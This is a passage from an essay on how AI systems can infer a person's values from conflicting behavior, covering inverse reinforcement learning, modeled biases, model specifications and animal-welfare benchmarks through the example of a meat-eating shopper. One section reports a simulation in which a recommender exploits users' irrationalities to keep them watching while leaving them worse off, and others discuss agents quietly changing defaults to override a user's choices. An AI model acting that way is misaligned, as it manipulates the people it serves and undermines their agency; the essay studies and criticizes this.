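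Another problem, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that if a planner and a reward function fit someone's behavior, the opposite planner and the opposite reward function fit it too. On the sensible reading, Maria enjoys good food, cares somewhat about cows, and pursues both imperfectly. On the reversed reading, she dislikes good food, wants cows to suffer, and tends to choose what she values less. The fourth row of the first table is a small example, with both β and the value difference negative. Simplicity hardly favors either reading, because the reversal adds only two minus signs, but an agent that adopted the reversed one would try to make Maria's dinners worse.

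The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Maria is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. They require only that operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a function take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. To design a language that makes the sensible account short, someone would first have to decide which account is sensible.

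They consider other measures of simplicity too. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores values, because that planner runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the values alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination of them, such as one that uses the first pair for Maria's dinners and the second for her shopping.

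The absurd accounts, such as the one in which Maria hates everything she does, are easy to dismiss. That leaves the first two rows of the first table, which both describe people who could easily exist. The theorem matters for the meat paradox because it shows that no amount of observation, and no general preference for simplicity, would settle which of the two is right.

### What more evidence would add

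If an observer already knows how someone makes decisions, more evidence can help a great deal, but some ambiguity remains when he sees her in only one kind of situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of such data removes it. For example, Maria might enjoy having ham in the refrigerator and feel an equal loss when she finishes it, or she might feel neither. If she has no preference for getting things sooner, the gain and the loss cancel, and she behaves the same way in both cases. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is harder to remove because it comes from not knowing how the person makes decisions.

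Changing the default is the obvious way to look for *b*. Suppose that Maria's household made plants the usual dish, so that a pull of the same strength now worked in the other direction, and that she then ate meat at two dinners in ten. The log-odds would be about −1.4. With β = 1, and *v* for the value of meat minus the value of plants, we would have

*v* + *b* = 2.2 and *v* − *b* = −1.4

so *v* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.8. Maria would slightly prefer meat, and the pull would explain most of her meat eating.

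But this works only if the default has no value to her. Asking for something else is a bother, as in the cafeterias that made vegetarian food the default, and she may also like eating what everyone else is eating. If so, some or all of the 1.8 is a preference and not a bias, and an agent that removed it from her values would ignore something she cares about. The experiment measures how much the default affects her, but someone still has to decide whether that effect is part of what she wants.

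Prices can help estimate β. Suppose Maria weighs a dollar the same way wherever she spends it, and adding $1 to the price of a meat dinner lowers the log-odds that she chooses it by 0.5. Then β is 0.5 per dollar, and the log-odds of 2.2 correspond to $4.40 a dinner. Meat could be worth $4.40 more to her than plants, or it could be worth $1.60 less, with the pull having the same effect as a $6 discount.

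Asking her has a similar problem. Suppose that whenever someone asks Maria which she would rather have for dinner, she says plants nine times in ten. She may feel a pull toward the answer that sounds better, which we can call *s*. With β = 1 again, her dinners and her answers give two equations:

*v* + *b* = 2.2 and −*v* + *s* = 2.2

Adding them cancels *v* and leaves *b* + *s* = 4.4. This is the total distortion in her answers and her dinners, but we can't tell from it which of them is distorted. She prefers plants by 2.2 if the distortion is all in her dinners, and meat by 2.2 if it is all in her answers.

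Maria's vote on caged eggs would add a third equation, but also new unknowns, such as how much she enjoys supporting a good cause and whether she expected to pay more for eggs. Each new kind of evidence is useful only with a model of how she produces it.

Looking inside Maria's head might help an observer infer her values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could read her thoughts could tell which calculation she made, but he would first have to know what the processes in her brain represent. With Maria, he would also have to decide whether the process that makes her reach for the ham is one of her values or an obstacle to them.

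### Learning or modeling the biases

A developer could try to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people moving around a grid. The method needed assumptions to work at all. The first was that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This still allows the reversed reading, so the paper also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the system already knows what they want in some of the tasks.

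Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used to learn it was so inexact that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

Neither assumption suits Maria well. If the system assumes that she is close to optimal, it will lean toward the row in which she eats meat because she prefers it, which is the point in dispute. The other assumption would let the system study her in a task where her goal is obvious, such as getting to work on time, and apply what it learned to her dinners. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a motive to avoid thinking about animals could affect what Maria eats but not how she gets to work.

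Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built particular biases into their model. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that leaves out such biases could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

They allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to near-term rewards. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated one plans around it.

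In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by a simulated person looking for lunch. Two ended at a donut shop and one at a vegetarian café, which the person reached by a longer route that avoided the donut shop. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because temptation could explain both the donuts and the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error includes an even split.

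People make this kind of inference about someone who walks around the block to avoid a burger stand, and a shopping agent could use it to look for signs of akrasia in Maria. But the inference depends on an assumption by Evans and colleagues that a person's values are what she prefers before the temptation is close. Their model also covers only a few biases, and it leaves out conformity and any beliefs about cows that Maria holds because she eats them.

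Even if a developer knows which bias to include, there can be several ways to model it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the example of someone who buys a gym membership because exercising would be worth it, but who may then go home instead. Researchers have to decide whether she foresees this when she pays, and their decision affects what they infer from the purchase. The same question arises when Maria buys a bag of lentils that she later throws away.

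Chan and colleagues found that irrationality can make values easier to infer. If Maria were perfectly rational, she would eat meat every night whether she preferred it slightly or strongly, so her dinners would show only which meal she preferred. If she follows the Boltzmann model and the observer knows β, the share of dinners with meat also shows how much she prefers meat.

They tested several biases in small artificial environments. At the right strength and with enough data, all but one made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four sets of preferences they had, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which set it was. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on their preferences, so watching them removed about half of that uncertainty.

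These benefits depend on modeling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated people with other biases as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than if the system had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough to do better, even if its strength was wrong. That could help Maria's agent, which might know that she has a habit without knowing how strong it is. But the agent would need to learn from some other source that this is a habit and not a preference. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function.

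People may also still be finding out what they like. Maria might eat meat mostly because she hasn't yet learned to cook lentils well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone still learning, under two assumptions about how that person learns.

The weaker one is that she has no regret in the long run, meaning her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but not, in general, how she values the rest. Someone who always orders the beef might like it far more than everything else on the menu, or might like everything equally.

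The stronger assumption is that Maria's choices follow the Boltzmann model and that her own estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones. In that case, an observer who knows β can recover the rewards up to a constant by averaging her choices over time. With β = 1, this method puts meat at 1.1 and plants at −1.1, a difference of 2.2. It would give the same answer if habit permanently biased her toward meat by 3 and she really preferred plants by 0.8, because it assumes that whatever distorts her choices eventually disappears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

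None of these methods solves the problem for meat, because each relies on an assumption about Maria's planner that her behavior can't confirm. Some of these assumptions are far more believable than others, though.

### Normative assumptions and who supplies them

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions concern which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must rely on normative assumptions too. Because people routinely agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share many of these assumptions.

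Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing, which most people would never think to write down. Another is that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste. Applied to Maria, this would put her concern for hens above her liking for eggs and settle much of the question before anyone looked at what she buys.

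Developers supply many of these assumptions, sometimes without realizing it. Gorman and Armstrong point out that developers may do this when they correct seemingly obvious errors or attach obvious labels to data. A developer who labels Maria's ham a "favorite" because she buys it every week has assumed that *b* is zero. Gorman and Armstrong think listing every assumption would be prohibitively complex, and expect developers to try some, see what the system does, and revise them.

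Maria could tell the agent which of her choices she regards as mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments about their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answer would also be behavior, and the agent would need a reason to trust it more than her choices about what to eat.

The same assumptions determine whether an agent is helping Maria or manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's values if it puts her in a situation where her actions serve those values badly. If Maria prefers meat by 2.2, an agent that quietly makes lentils the default is overriding her values. If she prefers plants by 0.8, that agent is helping her, and one that keeps suggesting ham is taking advantage of a habit.

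Gorman and Armstrong worry about that second possibility. In their simulation, a recommendation system that knew both a user's preferences and the user's irrationalities got people to finish its videos about 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose what the user would most enjoy got people to finish only about 46% of the time, but left them better off. The simulation assumes the difference between preferences and irrationalities, so it can't show how to tell them apart. But it shows why a grocer who knew the size of Maria's habit might not use that knowledge to help her.

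Evans and colleagues used other people's judgments as their standard of success, and a developer could likewise ask a panel what Maria really wants. But the judges in the study had no stake in whether a stranger preferred donuts. Nearly everyone on a panel of ordinary Americans would eat meat, and many would have their own reasons to call Maria's ham a preference, while a panel of vegetarians might be just as ready to call it a habit.

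## Which attitude an AI system should treat as the value

Maria's shopping agent has to act before anyone has settled what she values, so its developers need a rule for when her attitudes conflict. Suppose she asks it to plan her next ten dinners and to tell her how she should vote on a ban on farrowing crates, which would add about $20 a year to her grocery bill. Here is what the agent would do under six possible rules.

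| Rule | Ten dinners | Crate ban |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her purchases | Nine with meat, at the usual prices | Against, since she has never paid extra for pork from uncrated sows |
| Follow her stated concern | Meat and eggs from better farms | For |
| Follow her votes | No guidance | For, judging by her vote on caged eggs |
| Follow her second-order desires | Fewer with meat | No guidance, because her wish is about her own appetite |
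| Follow her informed judgment | Whatever she would choose if she knew the facts and thought them through | Whatever she would choose on the same terms |
| Treat no single preference as the target | Ask whether she wants help cutting down, then plan | Explain the effects on sows, prices and farmers, and leave the vote to her |

### What she buys

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, uses meat to distinguish two meanings of "human values." The first is what individuals ordinarily want, judging by what they do and how they spend their income. The second is what they would think morally right if they reflected for long enough, and they might conclude that hurting animals is wrong. Eating meat is generally acceptable by the first standard, and Barnett sees little pressure on people to reflect. He expects AI systems to serve the first kind of value.

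That is a forecast, but there is also a case for building agents that go by what people buy. When Maria buys eggs, she weighs the hens' welfare against her own money, which she doesn't have to do when she talks about them. An agent that goes by her purchases also doesn't have to guess at her moral views, and its developers have less room to substitute their own for hers.

The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* seems to support this approach. Between February and April 2026, 267 American adults each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries that could affect their pay. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, then made 13 more similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's earlier choices and another copy the person's written instructions, and asked each to predict the later choices.

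| What the model had to go on | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions, provided the choices were not too easy. The third row suggests that words can convey a preference almost as well as choices can, but that people have trouble finding the right words. These results are averages, and participants varied a good deal. The instructions worked better than the choices for 28% of them.

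These tasks hardly resemble a moral conflict. Only the participant gained or lost money from a lottery, and few people are ashamed of preferring a gamble. The researchers also scored the agents by how well they predicted what people chose next. That makes sense for lotteries, but in Maria's case it would assume that her choices are the right standard, which is the point in dispute. An agent that predicted she would buy ham every week would score very well, but its accuracy would not show that she was glad to have the ham.

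Her purchases are an even worse guide to her view of the crate ban, because buying bacon shows at most what she would pay to spare the sows used to produce her own pork.

### What she says and how she votes

One reply to Barnett is that people's values are what they would sincerely endorse if someone asked them without first trying to influence them. Maria can say that a hen's suffering matters to her, but when she buys eggs she can show this only through what she pays. She can also correct the agent if it has misunderstood her.

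This rule would change Maria's dinners less than one might expect. According to the same reply to Barnett, probably only a small share of people think eating meat is wrong, and even if others would come to think so after long reflection, that isn't their view now. Polls mostly support that estimate. A system that took most meat eaters at their word would therefore look for meat from better farms before it looked for meatless meals.

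The agent would still have to guess how much more Maria would pay for a carton, because a statement of concern doesn't include a price. Asking her may also create an attitude she didn't have before, as conceded in the reply to Barnett.

An instruction is different from a stated concern. If Maria says "buy cage-free eggs", she has made a decision about eggs, and the agent should carry it out even if she has bought eggs from caged hens for ten years. If she only says that she cares about hens, she has given the agent a reason to find out more.

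AI models already differ in how they treat such conflicts. In the lottery experiment, when the models had both a person's instructions and their earlier choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The researchers think the companies' training methods may explain the difference. If the same tendency carries over to groceries, the eggs Maria gets could depend on which company's model her agent uses.

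One argument for going by people's votes comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff. In the 1980s he argued that people have one set of preferences as consumers and another as citizens, and that public policy should follow the second. He asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have gone there to ski, but nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort.

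When Maria asks about the crate ban, Sagoff's argument is a good reason to give her vote on eggs more weight than her habit of eating bacon, because the egg law and the crate ban would both bind everyone. But she may have voted only to show which side she was on. Her vote also gives the agent no authority over her dinners, because she voted for a rule that applies to every shopper and has not asked anyone to enforce it on her alone.

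### Choices that contradict each other

Some economists have tried to judge a person's welfare from conflicting choices without deciding which ones show her real preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option is better for someone than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, regardless of their order on the menu or her mood. If her choice changes with these circumstances, the method doesn't rank the two options.

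Suppose Maria takes the chicken when it is on display and the lentils when she has to ask for the chicken. If the bother of asking counts only as a circumstance, neither dish ranks above the other. That seems honest, but it gives the agent no guidance in the kind of case where it needs some.

Bernheim and Rangel reduce the number of such cases by letting an analyst set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If Maria buys caged eggs only when she misreads "farm fresh" on the carton, and pays for cage-free eggs whenever she knows the difference, the analyst can drop the mistaken purchases, which leaves cage-free eggs ranked higher. This works well for a misread label but much less so for habit or social pressure, where it is unclear whether Maria has made a mistake.

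In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize the wider project of removing people's errors to uncover their true preferences. They argue that economists who do this picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that the agent's consistent preferences will emerge once the faults are corrected. But the economists have not shown that anyone contains such an agent. Someone who picks cake when it is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is there, may not have made any error in reasoning. She may just want different things in different settings.

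If this criticism is right, Maria may have no settled preference between chicken and lentils apart from the effect of the display. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows only that we can't identify her values from her behavior. The criticism has more force against an agent that dismisses Maria's choice of ham as a bias and claims to know what she would want without it than against Bernheim and Rangel's basic comparison, which doesn't need hidden preferences.

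Some choices may be better evidence of a person's values than others. Maria can misread a label whether or not she has an inner rational agent, and she would probably thank someone who pointed out the mistake.

### What she wants to want, and what she would conclude

In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, which comes close to treating second-order desires as the whole of a person's values. This view fits the way people talk about unwelcome cravings. Maria's wish to want less meat, unlike her purchases, is a judgment on her own appetite.

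But an agent can't satisfy that wish by taking ham off Maria's shopping list. She wants to stop wanting ham, and removing it may make her want it more. Finding a lentil dish she looks forward to would come closer. Her wish also doesn't give the agent permission to manage her choices. Many people who wish they exercised more would object if their phone canceled their taxi to make them walk.

Other theorists look past a person's present desires. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and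 were more the people they wished to be.

In simple cases, almost everyone accepts that an agent should not just act on a request that rests on a mistake. If Maria orders a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts, which make her ill, a good agent would not just place the order. If she buys eggs wrongly believing that the hens had room to walk around, she is making the same sort of mistake, and it would be odd to treat her purchase as informed.

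But facts are easier to supply than the results of moral reflection. Maria might decide after a month of reading that pigs have a right to life, or that she has worried about them too much. Surveys don't show which way people in general would move, either. Support for banning slaughterhouses was much lower in surveys that included an explanation and arguments on both sides than in those that didn't. Reading a few arguments is hardly deep reflection, but the difference counts against assuming that people who thought harder about meat would side with the animals.

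Maria's informed judgment may also depend on which arguments she reads first and who chooses them. If so, she could reach any of several informed judgments, and an agent that followed one would in effect be choosing among them. The agent can correct her factual mistakes without making that choice. It should leave the moral thinking to her, although it can help if she wants to do that thinking.

### Not looking for one true preference

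*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the shared aim of these rules, which is to find the preference an AI system should satisfy. It argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences can change over time and conflict across contexts. When preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to match them.

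They also doubt that a person's values can always be put on a single scale. Most methods assume that, at a given price, Maria prefers cage-free eggs, prefers caged ones, or is exactly indifferent. But she may have no answer to how many dollars a hen's comfort is worth. One alternative they list is to represent such values with intervals instead of single numbers.

Suppose Maria is sure she would pay 50 cents more for a carton of cage-free eggs and sure she wouldn't pay $5 more, but has never decided about the prices in between. An AI agent shopping for her can buy cage-free eggs when the premium is 50 cents or less and caged eggs when it is $5 or more. At $1.37, Maria has no preference for the agent to find. A system designed to find a single cutoff would make one up, such as the midpoint of $2.75, and buy the cage-free eggs as if Maria had decided.

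Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards. A general-purpose AI assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which a human can do without a theory of their employer's true self. A human assistant doing Maria's shopping would probably buy the usual eggs the first week and mention the alternatives. If Maria sighed that she ought to eat less meat, the assistant might ask whether she wanted to start on Monday.

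Different systems could have different standards. A dietitian's assistant might reasonably bring up Maria's meat eating without being asked. A supermarket's assistant should perhaps disclose that the supermarket earns more when she buys ham.

The proposal has its own weakness, because people who disagree about meat will also disagree about what a good assistant does. A vegan may think that a decent assistant would always mention the cages, while a pig farmer may call that nagging. Negotiation could produce a standard that is vague enough for both to accept but too vague to help with Maria's groceries. The agent still needs to know what she likes, so her preferences remain essential evidence even if they are no longer the target.

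For dinners, this is still the most sensible of the six rules, because it lets the agent ask Maria instead of guessing. She can say in a few seconds whether she wants fewer meat dinners, while a wrong guess could affect hundreds of meals. Her answer will be a decision about what the agent should do, not a revelation of her deeper self, and she is entitled to make that decision and change it later.

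### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a description of how their models should behave, and both come close to this approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says that models need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text also covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone prefers. Maria's remark about eating less meat is clearly this kind of context.

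The revised text also warns models against following instructions too literally and against undermining someone's agency by privately deciding what they "really" want (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction of the outcome as "a decision the user has already made".

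That rules out the strongest version of following Maria's informed judgment. Even if the model were 90% sure that she would give up pork after reading about farrowing crates, it could only offer her the reading. It also rules out secretly cutting down her meat because of a second-order desire. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For instance, the passage doesn't settle whether an agent should bring up Maria's wish once a year or at every dinner.

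Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for its own model, Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Claude as considering both "immediate desires and final goals". Maria's desire for ham would be an immediate desire, and her hope of eating less meat would be a final goal. But The Decoder quotes the constitution as telling Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Together, these passages suggest that Claude should keep her longer-term hope in mind when it plans her dinners, and leave the decision to her.

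One of the five values in OpenAI's revision is care, which, Newsroom America reports, includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Maria's egg purchases affect hens in the ordinary sense of the word. But someone who thinks only people count could read the phrase as covering only people, and the value would then give the agent no reason to consider the hens.

### One shopper and a whole state

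Maria's consent can settle a good deal about her own dinners, but not about a law such as a ban on farrowing crates, which also binds farmers and shoppers who voted against it. An AI system that advises a legislature therefore needs a way to handle conflicts between people's attitudes as well as conflicts within each person's.

If an AI system adds up people's preferences, the result depends on which preferences it counts. An adviser that counted Californians' egg purchases in 2018 might have concluded that the public didn't want the ban that voters then approved. Measuring preferences by willingness to pay can also let a rich shopper's mild concern outweigh a poor shopper's strong one.

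Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a sum of preferences may track neither people's welfare nor what is morally acceptable. They add that developers often mistake a judgment by one standard for an overall judgment. If Maria rates a pork recipe highly because it is easy to follow, she hasn't said that people should eat more pork. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for principles that people with different values could agree to, instead of totaling such ratings. For farm animals, that might mean asking which minimum standards people would accept for every farm, knowing what the standards would cost and that others disagree.

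For the crate ban, votes and informed public judgment should count for more than purchases. They bear on the right question, and a public debate gives the losing side a chance to object. If Maria only wants advice on her own vote, the agent can just explain how the crates work and what the ban would probably cost, and remind her how she voted on eggs if she finds that useful.

A shopping agent with enough customers can have as large an effect as a law. If an agent made cage-free eggs the default for ten million people and they all kept it, about ten million hens would leave their cages, at a cost of $34 a year per customer, or $340 million a year in total. A law with that effect would require a public decision, but a software company could change the default in an afternoon. Making caged eggs the default would affect just as many hens in the other direction.

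This is a reason for the developer to ask customers when they sign up, rather than count on them not to change the settings. The agent also has enough customers to coordinate their purchases, which a single shopper can't do. It could ask Maria whether she would pay the premium if, say, half the other customers did too. She might still prefer to let the others pay, but this offer is closer to what she voted for than any choice she has in the egg aisle.

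### Whether animals count only through people

Under the first five rules, a hen's suffering affects the agent's choice only as much as some person cares about it, or would on reflection. If Maria stopped caring about hens, her agent would stop giving weight to their cages, although the hens would suffer just as much.

Hardly anyone thinks that AI systems should treat other people this way. If Maria asked her agent to post false reviews that would ruin a neighbor's bakery, it should refuse, because the baker's interests limit what it may do for her whether or not she cares about them. The question is whether animals' interests limit the agent in the same way.

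The case for saying yes is that the baker matters because things can go badly for her, and things can go badly for a hen too. It would also be strange to measure the hen's importance entirely by the attitudes of people who eat her eggs, since eating animals may affect those attitudes.

The main objection is about authority. Nearly everyone agrees that ruining a bakery with lies is wrong, but only a small minority thinks that people should not eat meat. A company that built agents to refuse to order chicken would impose that minority's view on customers who never accepted it. Those customers would probably switch to a competitor, so the refusals would not help chickens either.

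But that objection applies to refusing, and an agent can give animals some weight of their own without refusing anything. If two cartons of eggs cost the same and Maria would like them equally, it can choose the one from uncaged hens. If she asks how the hens lived, it can answer truthfully, even if the answer makes her not want to eat the eggs. When it explains the crate ban, it can describe how the ban affects the sows as well as the price of bacon. None of this overrides Maria's decisions or requires the agent to prove first that she cares.

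How much further an agent should go depends on how much animals matter, and nobody can determine that by studying Maria's preferences. Agreement among stakeholders can't fully settle it either, because hens have a stake but can't negotiate. Somebody would have to speak for them, and people would disagree about who should do it.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. The code doesn't require any particular test for this risk.

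### What trained models do

Models also learn attitudes toward animals that nobody wrote into a specification. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 first-person statements about using animals. In a typical statement, the speaker is delighted with a soft, durable jacket made of pig leather. They asked each model whether the statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminated by species, and whether it was morally wrong.

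On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because every statement was meant to be speciesist, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The 34% can't show that models care less about animals than people do, because nobody gave people the same statements. Most Americans accept leather and meat, and might well have condemned fewer of the statements than the models did.

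The differences between uses of animals are more informative. The models condemned 49% of statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that this broadly matches Western norms, under which fur is controversial and meat is not.

SpeciesismBench left out cats and dogs, but a separate test compared animals Westerners eat with animals they don't. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they objected or refused 95% of the time. One of the four, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also objected to most phrases about farmed animals. The test was small, and these models are now old, so current ones may answer differently.

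Most meat eaters in the West would make the same distinction, so the result is unsurprising in models trained on human writing. But it matters for an agent that is supposed to help someone reflect. If Maria asked whether pigs deserve the same concern as her dog, one of these models might treat the difference between them as obvious.

Other results in the paper suggest that the models are not simply prejudiced against animals. Six of seven models scored well below the average American on a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes. Asked to choose between saving a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, all seven were neutral, while people favored the human. Yet the same models nearly always chose to save one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than adults or children. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give more weight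 to mental ability than to species. The results depend so much on the question that no single one is a sound basis for predicting what an agent would buy.

The travel-agent benchmark tested purchases directly by giving ten models the tools to book an outing and a request that didn't mention animal welfare. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral. On average, 65% of the options in a scenario avoided harm to animals, so an agent that booked at random would avoid harm 65% of the time.

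No model did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest at 19%. The researchers repeated each scenario with the prices, ratings or order of the options changed, so a cheaper or better-rated bullfight doesn't explain the results.

Random booking is an odd standard for a travel agent, however. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that a harmful option always matched the request best. An agent that ignored animals and always booked the best match would score zero, so even 19% is higher than indifference would produce. The researchers acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish disregard for animals from attention to the user's request, and they don't yet know what human travel agents would book.

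The benchmark also assumes an answer to whether animals' interests matter in themselves. If animals count only through the user's preferences, and the user asked for something very like a bullfight, booking one may be correct. It is a failure only if the bull matters for its own sake or the user would object after learning more.

The scores varied widely between activities. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to score better on activities where more of the public discussion was about animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). With so few scenarios the estimate is rough, but it fits the idea that models learn which uses of animals people argue about. Buying a supermarket chicken is much closer to the Orlando visit than to a bullfight in this respect, since few of the recipes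 and shopping lists that people write mention how the bird lived.

The researchers then changed only the description of the company the agent worked for, from a neutral booking service to a travel company that favored experiences good for people, animals and places. The new description didn't mention any particular activity, but the share of harmless bookings rose for every model, by 17 to 77 percentage points and by 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, but GPT-4.1 reached only 54%.

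So these models could take animals into account when a few words in their instructions gave them a reason to. The researchers note that the models may only have been following instructions, but for Maria the effect could be much the same. If her agent runs inside a supermarket's app, the supermarket writes those instructions. Whether the agent considers the hens may then depend less on what Maria has said, bought or voted for than on how the supermarket describes its brand.
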